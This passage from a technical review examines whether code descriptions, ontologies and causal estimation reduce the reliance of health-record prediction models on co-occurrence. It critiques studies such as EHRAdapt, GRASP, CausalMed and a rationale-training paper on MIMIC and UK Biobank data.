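Removing the descriptions raised the loss in every frequency group, and the increase was over ten times larger for rare events than for the most frequent ones. Removing the corrections raised the average loss even more, but it lowered the loss for events that appeared no more than five times in training. A correction learned from so few examples probably fits chance patterns in those patients' records, so the model predicts these events better from the description alone.

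### What shuffling the descriptions shows

Removing the descriptions also removes the projection, so a higher loss could mean only that the model has lost some capacity. Goncalves and colleagues therefore kept the projection and shuffled the description vectors among events of the same kind, so that one diagnosis received the vector of another. This changed only the match between events and their descriptions, leaving the set of vectors, the distances between them, the size of the model and the co-occurrence of events in the records the same.

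The loss rose in every frequency group and in all three training runs. It rose by 2.41 for the rarest group, events that had appeared once in training, by 3.57 for the next rarest and by 0.039 for the most common. With the correct descriptions, the model typically gave about 11 times as much probability to events in the rarest group and about 35 times as much to those in the next, but only 4% more to the most common.

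Co-occurrence in the records can't explain a difference between two models trained on the same records, so this difference is strong evidence that the model uses the correct descriptions. Shuffling the vectors is also a cleaner test than replacing names with meaningless identifiers, as in the tEHR study, because the shuffled vectors are the same kind of input as the correct ones.

The factor of 11 for rare events, though, compares correct descriptions with wrong ones, and having no description might be less harmful than having a wrong one. A wrong description can mislead the model, and an event with a single training example offers little chance to correct the error. On average, shuffling the descriptions raised the loss by only 0.04, compared with 0.11 for removing them, so much of the average benefit of the description part doesn't depend on the descriptions being correct.

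The most common events made up 98.6% of the test predictions, and for these the model did almost as well with the wrong descriptions. It could evidently learn most of what it needed about them from where they appeared in the records. Descriptions seem to make up for missing co-occurrence data more than they replace co-occurrence where data is plentiful. Common codes are also the ones with enough data to support a shortcut, so descriptions alone probably won't remove the reliance.

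### Rare diseases

Goncalves and colleagues also used EHRAdapt to recognise infectious diseases from a patient's events in the previous two months. They trained a simple classifier on some years and tested it on the next, from 2020 to 2022. For the six rarest groups of diseases, EHRAdapt's average AUPRC was 0.233 to 0.247, depending on the language model, compared with 0.190 for a random forest trained on event counts. Without descriptions, EHRAdapt's score fell by 0.036 to 0.051 for the rare groups and by 0.013 to 0.025 for seven more common diseases.

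Removing the corrections improved the prediction of rare events but lowered the score for rare diseases by 0.009 to 0.021. This is probably because the signs of a rare disease are often common events, such as a stool test or a prescription for antibiotics, and the corrections help with common events.

Names alone did not produce these gains. Goncalves and colleagues trained the same language models on the same patients' records written out as text, and these versions scored 0.088 to 0.117 on the rare groups, well below the simple counts. Text takes about 27 tokens per event, so these models had far fewer predictions to learn from per unit of computation. They also represented each patient by an average over the whole text, which may have diluted the few informative events.

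The researchers ran the shuffling test only on next-event prediction and with only one of the three language models. Shuffled descriptions might have improved the disease predictions too, if part of the benefit came from the extra capacity. All the patients belonged to one health system.

### How closely should embeddings follow an ontology?

EHRAdapt performed worse when its embeddings had to follow medical knowledge more closely. In another version of the model, Goncalves and colleagues fixed the projection so that it preserved every angle between the description vectors. The loss rose in every frequency group, and the score for rare diseases fell by 0.032 to 0.040. The model evidently predicts better when it can change how similar two events are as it learns from patients.

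Touchent and de La Clergerie (2026), in *OntoBook*, found something similar with French medical codes. They generated random walks through an ontology, following links such as "is a kind of" and "causes", and had a large language model rewrite the walks as textbook prose. They then trained a smaller language model to fill in hidden words in this text and to predict the relation between two codes, and fine-tuned it to assign codes to clinical documents. They also measured the correlation between distances in the embeddings and distances in the ontology, where 1 would be perfect.

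| Training | Correlation with ontology distances | Average F1 on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and hidden codes | 0.397 | 47.6 |
| Hidden words | 0.287 | 48.7 |
| Relations only | 0.203 | 39.9 |
| No additional training | 0.195 | 47.7 |
| Hidden words and relations (OntoBook) | 0.073 | 52.5 |

In Touchent and de La Clergerie's main comparison of three models, the one closest to the ontology performed worst and the one furthest from it performed best. They conclude that flexible embeddings are more useful than ones that preserve the ontology's structure exactly. The model trained only on relations doesn't fit this pattern, since it was not especially close to the ontology and did much worse than all the others. It is safer to conclude that closeness to an ontology is a poor guide to a model's performance.

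It is also unclear how much of OntoBook's gain comes from medical relations. On a benchmark for coding diseases, a model trained on a drug classification scored 36.1, compared with 32.2 for the model trained on the diagnosis ontology. The drug classification is only a hierarchy of drugs, with no links to diseases. Touchent and de La Clergerie suggest that knowledge about drugs and diseases carries over, but the model may have benefited simply from being trained on more medical prose. Assigning codes to a document that already describes the disease is also a different problem from forecasting a disease from earlier codes.

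Thukral and colleagues (June 2026) compared two ways of adding the ICD hierarchy. One adds vectors for the start of each code to the code's own vector, so a hip fracture coded S72.001A also gets vectors for S, S7 and S72. The other adds each code's broader categories to the graph the model learns its vectors from, which links codes with high PMI. On two tasks from MIMIC-IV, they compared a version of each model without the hierarchy to seven versions that used different combinations of three levels.

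The hierarchy significantly improved AUROC in 26 of the 28 comparisons, but the gains were small. For predicting readmission within 30 days, the best versions raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.692 with added vectors and from 0.699 to 0.711 with the graph. For predicting whether the next admission would be an emergency, they raised it from 0.768 to 0.794 with added vectors and from 0.750 to 0.758 with the graph.

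Thukral and colleagues also report that the hierarchy gave the graph embeddings a clearer clinical structure. The average similarity of codes with the same first two characters rose from 0.286 to 0.357. But the similarity of codes that shared only a chapter, a much broader category, rose slightly more, from 0.267 to 0.344. The hierarchy therefore drew the codes in a chapter closer together without separating its families of diseases more sharply. Shuffling codes among categories, as Goncalves and colleagues did with descriptions, would show whether the gains in accuracy depend on the categories being medically correct.

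### Transfer between hospitals and countries

Accuracy at another hospital is better evidence of reduced reliance on co-occurrence than accuracy at the training hospital, because a model can't benefit elsewhere from practices specific to the training hospital. If medical knowledge about codes makes a model rely on more stable patterns, its advantage over a model without that knowledge should be larger at the new hospital. But code descriptions also help a model use the new hospital's unfamiliar codes, which may give it an advantage without reducing its reliance on co-occurrence.

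The ICD hierarchy has had mixed results. Thukral and colleagues applied their models to eICU, a dataset of intensive care stays from more than 200 American hospitals, to predict a return to intensive care during the same hospital stay. They trained only a final classifier on the new patients. The full hierarchy raised the graph model's AUROC from 0.565 to 0.587, and six of the seven versions were significantly better than the one without a hierarchy. With added vectors, only one of the seven versions was significantly better, with an AUROC of 0.571. All these scores are close to chance. Thukral and colleagues suggest that the graph may transfer better because the relations between codes it learns from co-occurrence are more stable across institutions, which would be a reason to use co-occurrence.

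Kim and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV and tested them, without further training, on patients at Stanford and at Seoul National University Hospital. Adding MedRep to Med-BERT raised average AUROC for death, long stays and readmission by 0.010 on new MIMIC-IV patients (from 0.855 to 0.865) and by 0.056 at the other hospitals (from 0.715 to 0.771). The average for the other hospitals leaves out long stays in Seoul, which none of the models could predict.

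Much of this may come from recognising more codes. Codes absent from MIMIC-IV made up 19% of the recorded events at Stanford and 36% in Seoul. Many were probably near-duplicates of codes that were in it, since the vocabulary has separate identifiers for aspirin 100 mg as a tablet, as a capsule and as a particular company's tablet. On its own, Med-BERT treats an unfamiliar identifier as unknown, while MedRep has a vector for it.

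MedRep also randomly replaces some codes in the training data with one of their 30 nearest neighbours, which should make a model depend less on exact codes. When Kim and colleagues added the parts of MedRep to Med-BERT separately, descriptions raised the average AUROC over all hospitals from 0.768 to 0.788. Adding only the vocabulary links or only the random replacements to the descriptions lowered it slightly, but adding both raised it to 0.806. The links may improve the choice of neighbours, so that the replacements are closer in meaning to the original codes.

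Hegselmann and colleagues separated the two explanations more directly. When they restricted their language model to the codes that CLMBR-T-base could also use, its lead over that model in UK Biobank fell by about half, and the number of tasks on which it was significantly better fell from six of 25 to two. But they trained the final classifiers on UK Biobank patients, so the comparison doesn't test whether associations learned in one country hold in another.

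### From Britain to Finland and New York

The largest test of transfer is *Large Language Models Improve Transferability of Electronic Health Record-based Predictions Across Countries* by Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026), which tests a model called GRASP. *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a HealthManagement.org article about the study, describes the design. An OpenAI embedding model turns the description of each code into a vector, and a Transformer uses these vectors, with the patient's age and sex, to predict the risk of 21 diseases and of death. The researchers trained it on 391,921 people in UK Biobank and applied it without further training to 253,991 people in FinnGen, a Finnish research project, and 386,755 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They ignored the first two years after the prediction, which makes it harder for a model to score well by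 detecting diseases that doctors were already investigating.

Accuracy here is measured by the C-index, which resembles AUROC but accounts for time. It is the probability that, of two people, the one who develops the disease earlier has the higher predicted risk. In UK Biobank, GRASP improved the C-index by an average of 0.081 over a model that used only age and sex. The same kind of Transformer with random vectors in place of descriptions improved it by 0.069, and boosted trees by 0.078. GRASP was not significantly better than either for any single outcome.

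Most of GRASP's benefit appeared outside UK Biobank. In Finland, its average improvement was 88% higher than that of models without language, and in New York it was 47% higher. It was significantly better for 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland and five in New York. In UK Biobank, its average improvement was only 17% higher than that of the random-vector model.

In these comparisons, the researchers had already translated all three sets of records into a common vocabulary. To test whether GRASP needed this translation, they gave it New York's original ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Its average improvement over age and sex fell from 0.056 to 0.036, so it kept about two thirds of the benefit. The boosted trees could not use the original codes at all, because they had no way to connect them to the codes they were trained on.

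Kirchler and colleagues also compared predictions with polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's inherited risk of a disease from many genetic variants. GRASP's predictions correlated significantly better with these scores for 62% of diseases. This is useful evidence because a hospital's coding habits don't affect patients' genes. Predictions that reflected only who gets a diagnosis, and not who has the disease, would be unlikely to track genetic risk. The comparison still doesn't show which codes GRASP relied on.

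Transfer to another country would not by itself show that a model uses the meaning of codes. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* tested risk scores based on people's medical histories in Finland, Estonia and Britain. The scores for asthma, depression, type 2 diabetes, knee osteoarthritis and gout improved predictions in all three countries. Many associations between diseases are stable across countries, so a model can learn them from co-occurrence in one country and still predict well in another. GRASP's lead over the same kind of network without descriptions is therefore more informative than its transfer.

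### When recognising a code makes predictions worse

Descriptions help a model carry over whatever it has learned, including its shortcuts. In the two-hospital example, code S comes from a software bundle that is correlated with the disease at the first hospital but not at the second. Suppose the second hospital uses the same name for S but a different identifier, and both hospitals use the same identifier for C, the clinically central finding.

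A model with descriptions would use both codes and make the same errors as in the original example, with an AUROC of 0.67. A model without descriptions could not use S and would treat every patient as lacking it. Its predicted risks would be too low, but it would rank patients better, with an AUROC of 0.80, because it would rank them by C alone, without the shortcut S.

The example is artificial, and the results from Finland, New York, Stanford and Seoul suggest that the codes a model gains are more often useful than harmful. But an average gain can hide harm from particular associations. To detect it, researchers would have to examine both overall accuracy and predictions for patients with a suspect code.

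### Do descriptions contain co-occurrence of their own?

More fundamentally, the added knowledge may itself be a form of co-occurrence. Language models learn which words appear together, so an embedding of "type 2 diabetes" may be close to one of "hypertension" because articles often mention both. MedRep might strengthen such links because it uses a language model to describe each code's clinical background, and a description of diabetes could easily mention hypertension. Ontologies are less prone to this problem because experts define their relations. Still, the ontology vectors that Elhussein and colleagues built without patient data had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence in UK Biobank.

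Such a correlation is not necessarily a bad sign, because diseases of the same organ are close together in an ontology and often occur in the same patients for medical reasons. An association that appears throughout the medical literature is also more likely to hold in the next hospital than one created by a single hospital's software. The correlation is more concerning when the text comes from the hospital under study. BioClinBERT, one of the language models that Elhussein and colleagues tested, was trained partly on MIMIC clinical notes, so it could bring that hospital's habits into a model of MIMIC-IV codes. Text also has misleading associations of its own, such as the link between alcohol and drug use that led Llama-70B to report drug use where there was none.

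GRASP provides some indirect evidence against the objection. According to *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, adding more ontology relations to the descriptions made little difference, and other biomedical embeddings gave similar improvements over random vectors. If GRASP depended on associations peculiar to one language model's training text, the choice of embedding would probably matter more. A simpler explanation is that any reasonable embedding places two names for the same condition close together, a similarity that co-occurrence in records captures especially poorly.

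The shuffling test in EHRAdapt can't settle whether adding medical knowledge reduces the reliance on co-occurrence. Shuffling the vectors removes both the codes' correct meanings and any correct associations that BioLORD learned from text, and removing either could raise the model's loss.

Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes synonyms from conditions that are often mentioned together by extending the test that replaces an ICD-10 code for heart failure with its ICD-9 equivalent. They would also replace the original code with one for a condition that articles often mention alongside heart failure, chosen to be just as close to the original in the description embedding. If the model treats both replacements the same way, it is using closeness in the embedding without distinguishing the two relationships.

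To measure the effect on reliance, researchers could then train otherwise identical models with three sets of vectors: random ones, ones made from co-occurrence in medical articles, and ones made from strict definitions that leave out causes, treatments and accompanying diseases. The training data would have to come from several hospitals with different habits, because a model can't learn from one hospital's records that a code like S is unreliable. The researchers would then compare the models' predicted risk for patients with S alone at a new hospital. If strict definitions brought the prediction closer to the true risk than the vectors from articles did, that would be direct evidence that meaning reduces reliance on co-occurrence.

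## Can a model learn which drug treats which disease?

A knowledge graph can supply the fact that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. Drug recommendation models usually have to infer such links from patients' records, which list each visit's diagnoses and drugs but not which drug was for which diagnosis. Several recent models estimate the missing links with methods from causal inference, and they match doctors' prescriptions slightly better than earlier models. This is weak evidence that they have learned which drug treats which disease, because a model can also match prescriptions by copying old ones. The models' developers illustrated some links with example patients but did not systematically check the links against the drugs' known uses.

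### Nine possible links in one visit

Suppose a patient leaves hospital with three diagnoses (type 2 diabetes, hypertension and pneumonia) and three drugs (metformin, lisinopril and the antibiotic ceftriaxone). That makes nine possible pairs of a diagnosis and a drug, but the drug treats the disease in only three of them. Matching them is harder in real admissions. The 462,084 MIMIC-IV admissions in *ARMED* (2026) average 12.8 diagnoses and 12.4 drug classes, which makes about 159 possible pairs for a typical admission.

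Data from many visits helps a model learn which drug treats which disease, but it isn't enough. In an invented example of 1,000 hospital stays, doctors give each drug for only one diagnosis. Of the 300 patients with diabetes, 240 also have hypertension, while pneumonia is unrelated to either.

| Patients with | Given metformin | Given lisinopril | Given ceftriaxone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes (300) | 70% | 48% | 8% |
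| Hypertension (500) | 34% | 60% | 8% |
| Pneumonia (100) | 21% | 30% | 80% |

Lisinopril appears with pneumonia only because it is a common drug, and with diabetes because most patients with diabetes also have hypertension. PMI corrects for how common a drug is, so the PMI of pneumonia and lisinopril would be 0. The PMI of diabetes and lisinopril would still be ln(0.48/0.30), or 0.47.

*Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* gives this same pair as an example of the problem. Its method ignores a co-occurrence if the patient's notes also mention a known use for the drug, which requires a list of known uses.

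Few databases record the reason for a prescription. According to *DrugUtilisation*, researchers often have to guess the reason from diagnoses recorded around the time the patient started the drug. Even a clinician with the full record may be unsure why a drug was prescribed. *Analysis of Requirements for the Medication Profile* gives the example of amitriptyline, an antidepressant that doctors now also prescribe for nerve pain and to prevent migraine.

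### How CausalMed estimates the links

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CausalMed*, argue that most drugs are for one or two specific conditions, so a model should link individual diagnoses to individual drugs instead of matching whole sets. Their model first searches for a causal diagram, or graph, that connects diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The search algorithm, GIES, gives each candidate graph a score:

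S(G, U) = Σ s(Xᵢ, Paᵢ).

Here G is the graph and U is the distribution of codes in the records. Xᵢ is one code, Paᵢ is the set of codes with arrows pointing to it, and s measures how well those codes account for Xᵢ. The algorithm changes the graph step by step to improve the score. In the invented data, it should draw an arrow to metformin from diabetes but not from hypertension, because hypertension adds no information about metformin once diabetes is known.

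The second step estimates the size of each effect with a regression that adjusts for other codes. Overall, 34% of patients with hypertension receive metformin, compared with 8% of patients without hypertension. Among patients with diabetes, however, the figure is 70% whether or not they have hypertension, and nobody without diabetes receives the drug. The adjusted effect of hypertension on metformin use is therefore zero. An ordinary logistic regression that predicted metformin from all the diagnoses would give the same result without a causal graph.

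In the third step, a neural network sorts the links between current diagnoses and the drugs from the patient's previous visit into five types by the size of the effect, and learns separate weights for each type. It also weights each diagnosis by whether the graph shows it as a cause of other diagnoses, an effect of them, both or neither. Finally, the model combines the patient's visits, scores 131 drug classes and recommends those that score at least 0.5.

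Li, Liang and colleagues describe the estimates as therapeutic effects, but the regression treats the diagnosis as the cause and the prescription as the outcome, and it uses no information about whether the patient got better. If doctors routinely prescribed a useless drug for a disease, the estimated effect would be large. At best, the model can learn what doctors prescribe for each disease, which is more specific than learning which codes appear together.

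### Replacing causal effects with co-occurrence

Researchers usually score these models by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of drugs in both the recommendation and the prescription divided by the number in either. If a doctor prescribes metformin, lisinopril and ceftriaxone, and the model recommends metformin, lisinopril and omeprazole, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

CausalMed scored 0.5389 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.5312 for the best earlier model. To test whether causality mattered, Li, Liang and colleagues replaced the causal effects with co-occurrence rates. This version did worse, though they show the results only in a chart. But it also lacked the weighting of diagnoses by role, so the difference can't be attributed to the causal effects alone.

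Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a cleaner comparison for *CIDGMed*, a later model from the same group. CIDGMed adds information about the molecules in each drug. It also corrects the final recommendations, raising a drug's probability if its largest estimated effect for any current diagnosis or procedure is at least 0.97 and lowering it if that effect is below 0.90.

| Version | Jaccard, MIMIC-III | Jaccard, MIMIC-IV |
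|---|---|---|
| CausalMed | 0.5389 | 0.4899 |
| Without causal effects | 0.5369 | 0.4878 |
| Without diagnosis roles | 0.5324 | 0.4838 |
| Without either | 0.5339 | 0.4847 |
| CIDGMed | 0.5526 | 0.5019 |
| Co-occurrence rates instead of causal effects in the network | 0.5484 | 0.4874 |
| Without the final correction | 0.5357 | 0.4798 |
| Co-occurrence rates, no molecules and no correction | 0.5336 | 0.4836 |

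Replacing the causal effects in CIDGMed's network lowered the score by 0.0042 on MIMIC-III and 0.0145 on MIMIC-IV. If the recommended and prescribed drugs for a visit come to 25 in total, a difference of 0.0042 equals about one more correct drug every ten visits. The altered version still used causal effects in its final correction, so the comparison may understate their contribution.

Other rows suggest that the benefit depends on the rest of the model. Without the final correction, CIDGMed did worse on MIMIC-IV than the version with only co-occurrence rates and no molecules. In CausalMed, adding causal effects to the version that had neither causal effects nor diagnosis roles lowered the score on both datasets, although Li, Liang and colleagues describe the change as an improvement. The effects helped only when combined with the diagnosis roles.

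Co-occurrence rates are also a weak baseline, because they don't correct for how common a drug is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) or an ordinary regression would be a harder test.

### The mineral supplement

Liang and colleagues give the example of a MIMIC-III patient for whom co-occurrence linked "other mineral supplements" to three diagnoses and a procedure, while causal estimation linked the supplements only to a deficiency of B-complex vitamins.

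The one link that remains of the four may still be wrong, because minerals do not treat a vitamin deficiency. A malnourished patient might well receive both vitamins and minerals, so the link could be another co-occurrence. Its estimated effect was also between 0.90 and 0.97, below the level at which Liang and colleagues consider a relationship directly causal. They tried cutoffs from 0.5 to 1 and examined how the recommendations changed, so the cutoffs don't come from medical evidence about which links are real.

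Their error analysis also shows that the original problem persists. CIDGMed missed about 24% of the prescribed drugs on MIMIC-III. They attribute this mainly to drugs that rarely appear in the records. The model also tended to recommend common drugs too often.

### What later models changed

Ren, Ju and Lee (2025), in *CafeMed*, criticize CausalMed for using fixed causal effects that do not adapt to the patient. Their model starts by averaging each diagnosis's effects over all drugs:

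τ̄ᵢ = (1/|M|) Σ τᵢⱼ,

where τᵢⱼ is the effect of diagnosis i on drug j and |M| is the number of drugs. A small network turns this average into a set of weights for the diagnosis's embedding. The average discards the information about which drug goes with which disease. A diagnosis with an effect of 0.9 on metformin and 0.1 on lisinopril would get the same value as one with the two effects reversed. Ren and colleagues say that the weights adapt to the patient's state, but their formula uses only this average.

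CafeMed also combines diagnoses, procedures and previous drugs earlier than CausalMed does. It scored 0.5431 on MIMIC-III, slightly above CausalMed but below CIDGMed, which the paper doesn't include in its comparison. Removing the causal weights lowered the score to 0.5402, and removing the module that combines the inputs lowered it to 0.5342. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the model combines its inputs.

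More recent models also draw on outside knowledge. *GraphDiffMed* (2026) adds pharmacological knowledge to the model's attention and reports a higher Jaccard score than CIDGMed on MIMIC-III. In *RES-MR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model with a reward based partly on overlap with the prescription. The reward also credits drugs that resemble known treatments for the patient's conditions, even if the doctor chose something else. This is closer to rewarding a model for learning which drugs treat which diseases, but the paper's main accuracy scores still measure overlap with the prescription.

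### What the records leave out

Adjustment works only for conditions that are in the record. Suppose coders in the invented hospital leave out the diabetes code for 100 of the 300 patients with diabetes, regardless of whether they have hypertension. Among the 800 patients without a diabetes code, 56 of the 340 with hypertension receive metformin (16%), compared with 14 of the 460 without it (3%). After adjustment for the diabetes code, hypertension would appear to make metformin more than five times as likely in this group. The comparison of diagnosis codes with laboratory results in Toronto and Stanford showed that such gaps are common in real records.

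This is unmeasured confounding, in which something missing from the data influences both variables. The review *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) calls it a major problem for causal inference from these records. One remedy it describes is to use an outside influence on treatment, such as a randomized hospital drug policy. CausalMed and its successors instead adjust for recorded codes.

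The direction of an arrow can also be wrong. A drug may cause a diagnosis as a side effect, and because coders assign diagnosis codes after discharge, the codes do not show whether the drug or the diagnosis came first. GIES can use experimental data to help determine an arrow's direction, but ordinary hospital records contain none.

Estimating a drug's effect on the patient is even harder. In *FlatASCEND* (2026), a model trained to generate patient records associated insulin with higher blood sugar, although insulin lowers it. Doctors give insulin to patients whose blood sugar is already high, and the model had learned that pattern.

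### Why overlap with prescriptions is a poor test

Suppose a patient took metformin, lisinopril, omeprazole and atorvastatin at her last visit, and her doctor now adds ceftriaxone for pneumonia. A model that copies the old list gets four of the five drugs right and scores 0.8, though it recommends nothing for the pneumonia. A model that adds ceftriaxone but omits omeprazole also scores 0.8.

Some recommendation models are designed to copy drugs from the patient's history. *Large Language Model Distilling Medication Recommendation Model* (2024) explains that COGNet, the best earlier model in CausalMed's comparison, can copy any drug the patient has taken before. CausalMed also receives the drugs from the previous visit. Copying is often reasonable, because patients stay on many drugs for years, but it requires no knowledge of what the drugs are for. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning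 for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) examines continued drugs separately from those new to the patient's record, which is more informative because a model can't copy a new drug from the patient's history.

Even for new drugs, a model could score well by learning which prescriptions usually accompany which diagnoses at one hospital. It would also lose points for predicting a suitable drug that the doctor didn't choose.

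Broad drug classes make overlap easier to achieve. *RxEval* (2026) criticizes the usual set-up because it combines clinically different drugs into one class and predicts a whole admission's drugs at once from diagnosis codes. When Wang and colleagues kept individual drugs, COGNet scored 0.238 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.531 with drug classes. They also prepared the data differently in other ways, so the drug labels may not explain the whole drop.

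The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) repeats the claim that CausalMed replaces co-occurrence with causal links and reports the model's accuracy on MIMIC. That accuracy is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, because a model that relied entirely on co-occurrence could be just as accurate.

### Checking the links themselves

A more direct test would compare a model's links with approved indications. Séverac, Sauleau and colleagues (2015) did this for rules based on co-occurrence in *Non-redundant association rules between diseases and medications*, using 1,440 stays in a cardiology department in Strasbourg. The drugs came from medication lists and the diagnoses from discharge letters. Of the 910 rules that linked one drug to one diagnosis, only 53 matched an approved indication.

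Séverac and colleagues found it helpful to rank the rules by a score that combined six measures of association. Eight of the ten highest-scoring rules were correct. One of the two errors linked vitamin K to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Many patients with this condition take anticoagulants, and vitamin K reverses some of them. On the separate test data, 27% of the rules they accepted using the score were correct. The errors included metformin for hypertension, which they attribute to the overlap between diabetes and hypertension, and three rules that described side effects.

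A test of whether a model has learned which drug treats which disease needs difficult wrong pairs, because co-occurrence can do fairly well without any causal method. In *Inference of Dependency Knowledge Graph for Electronic Health Records* (2023), embeddings based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of co-occurrence, detected known disease–drug pairs with an AUROC of 0.823. To show whether causal estimation adds anything, the test should include many wrong pairs in which the drug treats a disease that often accompanies the one listed, such as metformin, a diabetes drug, paired with hypertension.

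*An updated, computable MEDication-Indication resource for biomedical research* (Zheng, Kerchberger and colleagues, 2021) presents MEDI-2, a possible answer key that links 3,031 drugs to ICD codes for both approved and off-label uses. In a manual review, about 60% of its pairs were correct, and it contained 89% of the true pairs. A stricter subset was 92% correct but contained only 65% of the true pairs. Researchers could take right pairs from the strict subset and wrong pairs from combinations missing from the full list. A clinician would still need to check a sample, because the full list also omits some true uses.

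The test should also distinguish treatment from other medical relations. *LABEL* (2026) uses four categories for sentences that mention a drug and a disease: the drug treats the disease, patients with the disease must not take it, it may cause or worsen the disease, or there is no clinical link. A method that ranked side effects as highly as indications would have found medically meaningful pairs without learning which drugs treat which diseases.

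With such an answer key, researchers could rank the same pairs by co-occurrence rate, PMI, an ordinary regression and CausalMed's causal effects. If the causal effects ranked true indications higher than the other three did, especially among the difficult pairs, this would support the claim that they capture treatment links better.

Knowing a drug's possible uses is not enough to tell why a particular patient takes it. *Leveraging LLMs for Predicting Unknown Diagnoses from Clinical Notes* (Albassam, Cross and Zhai, 2025) introduced a small dataset of 240 drug–diagnosis pairs from 20 MIMIC-IV notes. GPT-3.5 identified the correct diagnosis for 75% of the drugs when the researchers took the most common answer from five settings. The dataset probably favours GPT-3.5, because the model had proposed the diagnoses that a clinical expert then reviewed. Pairs that clinicians chose independently would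 be a fairer test.

Accurate drug-disease links would not prove that the recommendation model uses them. Researchers could test this by taking the records of patients with diabetes, hypertension and pneumonia but no earlier prescriptions, and removing one diagnosis at a time. Removing diabetes should greatly lower the score for metformin and barely change the scores for lisinopril and ceftriaxone. If removing hypertension lowered metformin's score nearly as much, the model would be relying on the co-occurrence of the two diseases.

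## Does training on written explanations reduce the reliance?

There is little evidence so far that training a model on written explanations, or rationales, makes it depend more on medically relevant findings and less on codes that merely tend to accompany the disease. Rationales could help because they can identify which parts of a patient's record made heart failure likely, and why, while a label records only that she later developed it. But most studies measure only accuracy, and in the best-controlled one, training models to explain before answering made their predictions worse.

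### Explanations from a knowledge graph

In *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use the ICD-9 codes from one hospital visit to predict whether a patient would have a given disease at the next. They used MIMIC-III data and predicted ten diseases, some chronic (such as hypertension) and some acute (such as pneumonia). The written explanations drew on PrimeKG, a knowledge graph that links diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes.

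The researchers matched the codes to PrimeKG entries, by exact name or by the similarity of their text embeddings, and had GPT-4o check the matches. For each disease, GPT-4o picked the eight most relevant of the 1,513 matched codes. The researchers then computed the shortest paths in PrimeKG from those codes to the disease, and GPT-4o kept up to five of them. Finally, GPT-4o received a patient's codes, the paths and the correct answer, and wrote a step-by-step explanation as if it didn't know the answer. The researchers discarded explanations that reached the wrong conclusion and fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, on the rest.

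The instructions to GPT-4o warned about co-occurrence, for example that heart failure or a nitrate prescription does not prove that a patient has coronary artery disease. They also told GPT-4o to favour chronic diagnoses, which tend to persist, and to answer "no" by default for acute ones. A model could follow much of this advice by copying chronic diagnoses from one visit to the next, and the study does not appear to exclude patients who already had the disease.

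| Model | AUROC, 400 training visits | AUPRC, 400 training visits | AUROC, 1,000 training visits | AUPRC, 1,000 training visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 0.560 | 0.277 | 0.560 | 0.277 |
| Llama, trained on explanations | 0.668 | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.469 |
| Gemma, trained on explanations | 0.665 | 0.400 | 0.661 | 0.436 |
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.397 | 0.687 | 0.418 |
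| Boosted trees | 0.648 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.431 |

With 400 visits, the language models matched logistic regression. With 1,000, Llama did slightly better than logistic regression, while Gemma had a lower AUROC. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rise in AUPRC over the original language models comes from attention to "disease-relevant evidence over superficial code co-occurrence". But the original models had not been trained on this task, so fine-tuning them on the bare labels might have produced the same rise. The study did not include that comparison or measure what the models relied on.

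With 1,000 visits, Llama trained on explanations written without the PrimeKG knowledge graph had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.700 for the full method. The AUPRC was almost the same (0.464 against 0.469), and accuracy was slightly higher without the graph (0.861 against 0.854). The graph may therefore help the model rank patients. But the full model also receives evidence from the graph when it makes a prediction, so the gain might come from this extra input rather than from better training explanations. The paper gives a single result for each version, so chance is hard to rule out.

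### Why accuracy rose at the second hospital

Wang and colleagues also used their models, without further training, to predict cardiovascular disease within a year of a type 2 diabetes diagnosis in 36,611 patients at Emory Healthcare. Llama's accuracy was 0.40 before fine-tuning, 0.75 after training on 400 MIMIC-III visits and 0.77 after training on 1,000. Its AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.517 to 0.518 and then 0.535. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.77, but its AUROC fell from 0.505 to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

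Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right, so it depends heavily on how often a model predicts "yes". The models with an AUROC near 0.5 had an AUPRC of about 0.22, which suggests that about 22% of the patients had the outcome. If so, always predicting "no" would give an accuracy of 0.78, higher than that of any fine-tuned model. Predicting "yes" for a random 68% of patients would give 0.40, and for a random 2%, 0.77. Llama's entire gain in accuracy could therefore come from predicting "yes" less often, without any improvement in distinguishing patients who had the outcome from those who didn't.

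Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning mainly changed the models' decision rule at Emory and recommend recalibrating them for each new setting. The result is weak evidence of transfer. It also isn't a clean test of shortcuts, because the task changed along with the hospital.

Two clinical reviewers compared explanations from the fine-tuned Llama and the original on 115 cases. They preferred the fine-tuned model's explanations in 98.3% of cases for medical correctness and 94.8% for relevance. But the reviewers could see the true outcome, and the fine-tuned model was right far more often, which may have influenced their judgement of its reasoning.

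### The same patients with and without explanations

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and revised in October, focuses on the missing comparison with bare labels. The task was to predict whether a person would receive a first diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data covered 42,566 UK Biobank participants, of whom 8,802 developed dementia. The researchers matched the other participants to those with dementia by sex and by age at the end of the record. They also removed everything recorded in the last year before a dementia diagnosis, so a model could not use codes from the diagnostic work-up. Participants had an average of only 17.7 recorded features, mostly first occurrences of diseases, along with some cognitive test results and lifestyle factors.

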